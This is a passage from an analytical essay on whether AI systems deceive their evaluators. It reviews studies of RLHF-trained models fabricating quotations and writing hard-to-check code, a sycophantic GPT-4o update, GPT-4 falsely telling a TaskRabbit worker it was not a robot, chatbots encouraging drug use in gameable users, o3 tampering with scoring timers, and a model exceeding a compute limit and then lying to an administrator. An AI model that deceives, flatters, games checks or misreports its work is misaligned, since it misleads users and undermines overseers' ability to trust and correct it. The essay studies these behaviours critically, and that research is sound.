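Language models are harder to classify, because they respond to the meaning of what they read. The labelling model in ACES read a false claim that a puzzle needed tree traversal and repeated it in its label, as a credulous reader would. The judge in the collapsed training run cannot have been deceived by anything the response said, because neither "Thought Process:" nor a blank space makes a claim.

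Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the correct answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving it nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to school arithmetic problems fell from 88 percent to zero. On more general questions it fell only from 62 to 50 percent, so there must be other causes too. Where the explanation holds, the judge has no false belief about the response. It has accurately judged that its own solution matches the correct answer, when it was asked whether the response does.

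Asking the labelling model further questions might settle whether it was deceived. A person who believes that a puzzle needs tree traversal will also rely on that belief in other tasks, such as pointing to the line that does the traversing or planning a solution. If the model's other answers about the puzzle depended on the false description in the same way, it would be reasonable to say the model had been deceived. If it gave the wrong label but described the code correctly when asked, it had probably just copied the words. Pourcel and colleagues did not need to know which had happened, since removing the false description from the model's input works in either case.

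## Language models trained on human approval

Human judges may well approve a wrong answer that comes with a good argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing to people. The study was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A year later, three other researchers re-examined it in the conference's blog track. They found serious faults in the training and got the opposite result after changing it.

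### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, measures what the designers want, here a correct answer or a working program. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic imitation of such verdicts. The policy is trained only on $R^{\text{train}}$. If it learns to exploit a weakness in the imitation that people share, they will also approve more of its wrong answers.

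The people in this study only judged the models' answers from before and after training, unlike the robot hand's raters, who took part in training. Their mistakes show whether behaviour that succeeded with an automatic judge also succeeds with people.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer choices to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems that the model had to solve in Python. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

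For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's judgements of arguments that humans or GPT-4 had written about such questions. A general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two language models' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule instead. In a pilot study, their evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest official tests and 0 otherwise. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The true reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was only 0.49.

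The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge the answers to questions and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, especially anyone who simply agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they hired 20 students and kept 10, all with experience in Python. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

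Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. On 200 of these, the models from before and after training were both right or both wrong, which allowed a direct comparison. On the other 50, only one model was right. They then reweighted the results to match the ordinary mix of questions.

### More approval for wrong answers

In all three settings, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that both models got wrong.

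| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The first two columns also give a rough idea of where the extra approval went. Approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one both raise an evaluator's error rate, but the first raises approval and the second lowers it. For programming, errors and approval rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness stayed constant, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

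With the task-specific reward, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so the evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, about 5 more in every 100 answers judged. They ended up wrong more than half the time. This suggests that they were also losing their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, since it does not fit a simple account in which training made every argument more persuasive.

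The error rate rose for 71 percent of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76 percent with the general reward and 90 percent in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the overall result. Evaluators also put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

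Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than they had with the flawed reward. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused the earlier increase. On the reading questions, the models trained on the true reward often gave unconvincing arguments, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. The true reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the explanations.

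### Invented quotations and unreadable programs

Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained ones did it better. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The original model gave a vague argument about publishers having more money. The trained model supplied what looked like quotations with economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the trained model because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

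Other arguments used real fragments of the passage selectively, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks them up. The trained models also defended one answer consistently, whereas the original models sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. Flaws in the trained models' reasoning were usually subtle confusions about cause and effect.

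In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on their tests. Its programs also contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

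Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and "hack" human-written tests, but the results can be explained without any prediction. Simple tests resemble one another, whoever writes them, and a program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass most of them. The training reward depended on only two simple tests, so training could select for such programs even if the model had no representation of an evaluator.

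The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small detector that reads a network's internal activity. MacDiarmid and others had built one to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe is based on two short exchanges in which an assistant is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. The difference in the network's activity between the two gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity on a new output lies along it.

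This method ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3 percent of the time on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method, tried many versions and reported the best result, but even that was little better than guessing on their own model.

The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong, which would be evidence against modelled intent. But the probe may instead have been detecting the planted trigger, in which case it could also miss a model that deceives deliberately without a trigger. The failure is a reason not to test detectors only on planted deception, but it does not show whether the model represented its programs as wrong.

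### Passages cut to a tenth of their length

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) say they set out to extend the study, not to criticise it. They ran the original code on the reading questions with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published model from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

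The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and found that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the shortened one no longer contained enough to determine the answer. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2, the model that Wen and colleagues trained, can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the limit they chose was less than an eighth of that.

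During reinforcement learning, both reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response, without the passage. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these limits. A table in an appendix to that paper does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy the opening of each story. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

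### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, instead of answering first and justifying the answer afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52 to about 50 percent. (An appendix gives the rise as 36 to 70 percent, without explaining the lower starting point.)

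To find out which of these many changes mattered, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the policy needed the text to learn the task. But reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

That result weakens their claim that the original reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. Removing the text did not bring the hacking back, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it. They did not test these two changes separately, but they argue that either explanation would make the original finding look fragile, since it would depend on an older model or on small details of the prompts.

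The new prompts also describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Inventing evidence was one of the main tactics Wen and colleagues found. The marks allow a reward model to penalise that tactic without having the story, which may explain why reward hacking did not appear when the text was missing.

The definition of reward hacking is also narrow. Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance can still become better at convincing people, and only a study with people could rule that out. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, partly because each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days.

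The critics checked the code and data for the programming experiment and found that the code cut off 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. A tight limit favours dense programs, which might explain some of the model's unreadable code even if confusing people brought no reward. But the training reward was much closer to what evaluators do, and the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results.

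### The reply from Wen's team

Wen's team told the critics that the limits were part of the design. They argued that real judges often lack the time to read a long article for every answer, and that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

In a fuller reply, which appeared with another version of the critique, the team says it still considers the result unintended because it had not prompted the model to deceive, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. The team adds that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

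The argument that judges are busy reasonably explains why the reward model lacks the story, although even a hurried person can look up a quotation, as the study's evaluators could. It does not explain why the policy should also lack the story. Limited time makes answers harder for people to check, but it does not change what information the model has when it writes them.

The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", which in AI research means a system built to display a problem so that people can study it. The original paper had made the stronger claim that its training was standard, in contrast to earlier work that used rewards "designed to be hacked". For the reading questions, "model organism" fits the experiment better.

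Both teams agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how much misleading behaviour ordinary training produces. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique does not undermine that measurement. It casts doubt on whether a developer who gave the policy and the reward model the relevant text would get models like these.

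### Guessing without the facts

If a policy cannot know the answer, it may seem unfair to say that it exploits anyone by arguing well for a guess. A little algebra helps to separate the guess from the argument. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. The policy's average reward is

$$c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0$$

Greater accuracy raises this only in proportion to $a_1 - a_0$. A reward model without the story has little basis for rewarding correct answers more than incorrect ones, so that difference is close to zero. A policy without the story can also do little to raise $c$, which stays near one half. Training can therefore improve almost nothing except the reward an argument gets regardless of whether it is true.

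Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they trained on the true reward, which suggests that the policy could have found some right answers, perhaps from the wording of the options or from the minority of passages that contained the answer. But the ordinary training reward did little to encourage this.

An answer chosen at random is correct about half the time, and then it deserves the approval it earns. An invented quotation misleads a reader into believing that the story supports the answer, and the reward model could not check the quotation against the story. If exploitation means gaining reward from an evaluator's error, regardless of what happens inside the learner, then the invented quotations exploit the reward model's inability to check them, even if nothing in the policy represents them as false.

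The policy could also have presented B as a guess, the more likely answer given only the opening of the story. Evaluators would then have known how little to rely on it. The experiments do not show whether the policy represented its own ignorance, let alone hid it.

### Misleading claims with the facts available

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation if models make the same kind of claim when they have the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop where an assistant helped a customer choose among three products. The customer could see only the prices and asked about a particular feature. The researchers varied the assistant's information about the cheapest product: it had the feature, it lacked the feature, or the listing did not specify.

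When the listing did not mention the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before RLHF for customer satisfaction and in 84.5 percent afterwards. When the listing showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Guessing cannot explain the second increase, because the listing contained the correct answer.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model took to be true, by asking it multiple-choice questions and reading off the probabilities it gave to the options. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed the claims. They describe the result with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their "Bullshit Index" measures this as

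$$1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's estimated beliefs and its claims. An honest speaker has an $r$ near 1 and a consistent liar has an $r$ near −1, so both score close to 0. A speaker whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29.

The finding suggests indifference to the truth more than systematic lying, although the trained model still claimed the feature far more often when the product had it (97.8 percent) than when it did not. A habit of telling customers that the cheapest product has what they want would explain most of this behaviour. Such a habit would require the model to represent the customer's request, but not what the customer could check. The behaviour is still worse than in the reading task, because the model made false claims that its own information contradicted.

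The most damaging claims after training were often literally true. Selective truths, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, would pass any check for false statements. Liang and colleagues compared the customers' decisions and found that these claims were nearly twice as harmful as before training.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trace such problems to when people give feedback. A customer who rates the advice before using the product has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. When the researchers showed evaluators a plausible simulated outcome before they gave feedback, training produced better-aligned assistants in shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. The simulated outcome improved what evaluators could see, as the white lines did in the robot hand's scene.

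A judge with all the relevant text can still make exploitable mistakes if the task is too hard for it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as judge. The judge received the whole problem and the whole visible solution, but could solve only about two thirds of such problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77 percent.

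Kenton and colleagues got better results by having a second player, a critic, argue against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at about 75 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. But when critiques could be any length, the critic soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones.

This resolves part of the dispute over the reading questions. Reward hacking can occur even when the text is not withheld, including with a recent model and a harder task. But the judge was a program, and a careful person might not have made the same mistakes.

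### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

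OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

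The company calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison of the same training with and without the new reward. Several changes had each looked beneficial on their own. The account is still good evidence that the incentive matters outside the laboratory, because the developer should know how it trained the model and has little to gain from blaming its own reward.

It is less clear that anyone was deceived. A user who clicks thumbs-up because praise is pleasant has made no factual mistake and would probably click it again if fully informed. This case is closer to the boat in CoastRunners, where the score accurately measures the wrong thing. But a user who approves because the model has persuaded them that a reckless plan is sound holds a false belief, and would change their rating if better informed. Both users give the same thumbs-up, so the training data cannot distinguish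 the two cases.

OpenAI misjudged the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the positive results. It later said that the testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other measurements. A general tendency to agree would please users in the trial for the same reason that it earned reward in training, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was adapting its behaviour to the evaluations.

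Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback from users has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they distinguish it from feedback by annotators hired to judge answers. The difference matters because a developer can pay annotators to be accurate, as Wen and colleagues did, while users have no duty to be accurate and may enjoy being agreed with. The distinction is not always sharp, since Wen and colleagues' general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users chose the answers they preferred.

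After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials looked good. These measures help the company notice flattery before release. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change the reward itself.

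## Language models that describe their evaluator

Unlike the robot hand and Ofria's organisms, language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the person or program that will judge the result. A well-known example comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

### The worker who asked about robots

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one test in which the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. In its reasoning, the model wrote "I should not reveal that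 I am a robot" and added that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives the transcript and shows how much the researchers arranged. They told the model in its prompt that it could not process images and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with a balance of $250 and a "fake name", Mary Brown. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its typed commands and described each page in text.

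The worker opened the account without trouble. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and wrote that it could delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that line with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle and then asked the model whether it was a robot. Nobody gave the model a hint about how to answer, so it came up with both the plan to hide what it was and the excuse itself. The worker also solved a second puzzle, but the puzzle had timed out by then, and the researcher ended the test. OpenAI's summary omits the failed login.

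No researcher suggested the lie, but the set-up encouraged concealment. The prompt gave the model a fake name, which implied that it should pass for somebody else, and the worker already had reason to think that the customer was called Mary. The model's excuse was close to the truth, since it could not process images, but its denial that it was a robot was plainly false.

Even so, by writing that it should not reveal a fact, the model treated the worker as someone who did not yet know it, and nobody has found anything like this in the robot hand. The model then chose an excuse with the stated purpose of keeping the worker from finding out. This appears to fit all three parts of modelled intent, but the second part remains untested because nobody reran the conversation with a worker who said that a robot would be fine.

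Unlike the hand's raters, the worker did not score the model, and the centre could not train it further, so nothing in the test rewarded the plan that GPT-4 wrote down. OpenAI also warns that it cherry-picked the examples in the system card, so we cannot infer from this one how often GPT-4 would lie.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which judges differ and the model receives information about each of them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all of their settings, and had it talk to simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations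 as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

In one setting, the model had to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always failed. None of the users could see the error message, just as the evaluator in the software installer case could not see the errors that the installer discarded. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

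In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drug use or a temptation to steal. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the model received notes about the user, including character traits. The notes on one gameable user mentioned a tendency to follow suggestions without questioning them, while those on the other users suggested independence.

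When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The way the researchers chose training examples may help explain how so few users could have this effect. They trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, and if harmful replies to gameable users earned the highest ratings, 2 percent of the conversations could supply nearly a third of that sixteenth.

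Average scores would not reveal such a model. After training in which 2 percent of users were gameable, it did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues do not present the users' feedback as typical of real people. They argue that a small minority giving such feedback would be enough.

### Predicting a rating without modelling a belief

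To target users in this way, the model has to respond to signs of who will reward which reply. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the model has received, that a user is gameable. Suppose a harmful reply earns $g$ more than a sound one from a gameable user and $c$ less from anybody else. Training then favours the harmful reply when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

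If the gain and the loss are equal, $q$ must exceed one half. When 2 percent of users are gameable, a clue raises $q$ above one half only if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. Traits written specially for each group can easily be that informative.

The inequality has no term for what a user sees or believes, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that the clue need not relate to gullibility. Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and had them like red, while the others liked blue. The colour contained no information about anyone's beliefs, just as the fixed test numbers given to Ofria's organisms contained no information about Ofria. The model still learned to target users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the notes described gullible people. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

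In another version, the users' opening messages were identical, so a user's type became apparent only during the conversation. The model then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others. When both kinds of user are equally common and the gains and losses are equal, even a slight sign that a user is gameable satisfies the inequality, which may be why the model made so many mistakes. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on the proportion of gameable users.

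Adjusting to a user's traits is therefore not the same as modelling the user's beliefs. A shopkeeper can learn which customers respond to compliments without considering what they believe. Still, the language model's behaviour changes with the judge, which no one has shown for the robot hand.

The experiments also largely separate targeting from deception. In the booking setting, users falsely believed they had a booking, but the model did not need to distinguish between users. In the therapy setting, the users differed, but many wanted encouragement and got it, so they might have given the same ratings even if they had known all the facts.

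The model's written reasoning comes closer to modelled intent. Williams and colleagues took a version trained with users of whom 10 percent were gameable, gave it a private "scratchpad", and instructed it to keep asking why it had its goals. In one example, a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine asked whether to use it to get through a week of work. The model wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned to leave out the negative consequences, and then encouraged him to take the drug.

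Here the model mentions the user's beliefs and plans to reinforce them. But it had not used a scratchpad in training, and the researchers chose what they call "very extreme" instructions because milder ones had produced vague answers. In almost all the examples, the model justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues think training had distorted the model's reasoning so that it justified whatever behaviour training rewarded. In the booking setting, the scratchpad changed the behaviour they wanted to explain, because the model stopped inventing successful bookings when it used one, though it still did not mention the error.

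### Reasoning models and their scorers

Reinforcement learning trains more recent language models to reason at length before they answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested early versions of one such model, OpenAI's o3, in 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR found reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of all attempts, but the rate varied between tasks. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 instead tampered with the scoring, for example by making the timer record an implausibly short time.

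METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the AI systems knew that users did not intend such cheating, and cheated anyway. METR used the models' written reasoning to detect and catalogue the cases. The progress report does not give a figure for how often a model acknowledged that the behaviour was unwanted.

In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer repeated one of METR's tests on a small scale. The task was to speed up a program that trains a model, without changing the resulting model. The scorer compared the result with a reference copy, so o3 could score well by copying the reference and training nothing. A judging model classified all ten runs as cheating. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, but one visible fragment read "Real training is unnecessary for scoring".

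The engineer then told o3 that it had to train its own model rather than copy the reference, but this made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. Since the warning was about what the evaluator would do rather than what the user wanted, the result suggests that o3 was taking the evaluator's reaction into account. The drop is unlikely to be chance, even with ten runs each. But it comes from one warning on one task, and the word "cheating" may have had its own effect.

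Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a broader comparison in May 2026. All the leading models they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models did so least often. Most of the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

One setting tests whether a model treats its evaluators differently. The researchers instructed a customer-service agent to end each conversation with a link where the customer could rate its performance. One simulated customer was friendly, and another was rude and dissatisfied. The measure of gaming is how much more often the model left out the link with the rude customer. If it did so in 30 percent of rude conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones, the measure would be 20 percentage points. The comparison accounts for accidental omissions,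 which should be equally common with both customers. It does not rule out tact, since a model might avoid asking an angry person for a rating regardless of the likely rating.

The data-entry task gives more direct evidence. The model is asked to summarise a set of articles, one of which is missing. The user says a script will check the work later, and the model can read that script. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary that would pass. A user who relied on the script would wrongly conclude that the model had summarised every article.

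Models that had received reinforcement learning for reasoning were more likely to write about opportunities to game the evaluation, such as noting that they could score well without knowing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether these models reasoned about the opportunities more or only wrote about them more. The reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Many of the training tasks involved code, so some of the gaming may be a habit carried over from training.

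Explicit instructions help to distinguish gaming from misunderstanding, because a model that keeps using an exploit after being told not to is very unlikely to have misunderstood what the user wanted. When the researchers told the models not to use the exploit, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in a sales task where a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. It fell less in programming tasks where one of the tests required a wrong answer.

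Models in other tests also gamed the task despite instructions not to. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models, of which o3 gamed by far the most, often after being told not to. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* reports on four models in 24 scenarios. When the task was impossible, the models often cheated to pass the tests, even when the prompt prohibited it, and they often acknowledged that their approach was dishonest.

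A test by Apollo Research, which OpenAI describes in the same system card as METR's results, shows something closer to a plan to mislead somebody. A model was given 100 computing credits for a task that needed more. It was told not to change the limit, but raised it to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual allocation, the model replied that it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation of how its experiment had succeeded. Such an explanation is useful mainly for making the administrator believe the denial. But Apollo Research strongly nudges models to pursue their goal in these tests, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it usually does.

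### What written reasoning can prove

A stated plan is evidence of modelled intent if models that have the intention write such plans more often than models that do not. Let $a$ be the chance that a model which intends to cause a false belief says so in its reasoning. Let $b$ be the chance that a model without that intention writes the same thing anyway. By Bayes' rule, reading a stated plan multiplies the odds of intent by $a/b$, and finding none multiplies them by

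$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For illustration, suppose $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.02. A stated plan then multiplies the odds by 15, while the absence of one reduces them by only about 29%.

There are good reasons to think $b$ is above zero. Language models learn from human writing, which depicts many schemers, and a prompt can cast a model in a similar role, as the fake name may have done with GPT-4. The reasoning may also justify a behaviour without causing it, as Williams and colleagues suspect of their therapy chatbot.

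Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning guides its behaviour by changing the reasoning and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The hint in the CAPTCHA test did this by accident. When the researcher replaced the plan to use another copy of the model, GPT-4 followed the new line and returned to the worker, so the written reasoning guided its actions at that step. Nobody made a similar change to the line about making up an excuse.

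Silence is stronger evidence against intent when the behaviour requires written reasoning. METR gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without clues, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when they had used one. If a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. In such cases $a$ is close to 1. If $a$ were 0.95, silence would cut the odds of intent to about a twentieth of their previous value.

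Models often don't need written reasoning to game a task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two Claude models with and without it, and both gamed at least as often without it. The researchers also had limited access to the other models' reasoning, since most leading developers provide only summaries of it or none at all.

A model's final answer reveals even less. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an experiment in which METR gave GPT-5 tasks, some of which contained false information about the purpose of the test. The model was more likely to refuse a task when this information indicated that the test was for dangerous hacking abilities or that refusal was the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned this influence in its final output, although Ivanov says its reasoning seemed to show awareness of being evaluated.

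Silence is also becoming weaker evidence against intent, because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. If $a$ fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the invented example, silence would lower the odds of intent by only 8 percent, while a stated plan would still make them five times as high. The robot hand could not write anything, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero and its silence does not change the odds.

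## Which of these cases count as deception

Whether the robot hand deceived its raters depends partly on facts that nobody recorded and partly on what counts as deception. Most definitions require that someone ends up with a false belief, or at least with worse information than before. They also have to exclude honest mistakes, since a forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine misleads people without deceiving them. To do this, some definitions require an intention, while others require a benefit to the deceiver or a history of selection.

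### A regular pattern of false beliefs

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others, as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system meets this definition, even without beliefs or goals, if its behaviour regularly misleads people and the pattern results from optimising for something other than truth, such as approval. Park and colleagues suggest asking whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

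They count the robot hand as deceptive and trace its behaviour to the structure of its training, not to any strategy. Comparing it with a human is less helpful than it seems, because the comparison brings back the intention that the definition leaves out. If a person held a hand in front of a ball so that a camera appeared to show a grasp, we would call it deceptive because we would assume the person knew what the camera showed. If the person was reaching for the ball in the dark and stopped short, we would call it a mistake.

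Park and colleagues also count the behavior of Ofria's digital organisms as deception, comparing them to Volkswagen's diesel cars. Volkswagen programmed the cars to pollute little during emissions tests and up to 40 times the permitted amount otherwise. The organisms had a similar effect on their test, but nobody wrote their code in order to pass it. A test program has no beliefs, so the definition covers the organisms only if "belief" includes a program's test result. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* uses the same case to suggest that learning to deceive may not require explicit intent.

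In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. On one version, a system has beliefs and desires if we need them to explain what it does. For instance, a goal of getting the CAPTCHA solved easily explains why GPT-4 denied being a robot. A stricter version also requires internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour.

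Saying that the robot hand wants approval and believes the raters see a grasp explains its recorded behaviour no better than saying that it moves to a particular spot. The two explanations make different predictions only about other situations, such as when the camera is moved.

### Fireflies, signals and functions

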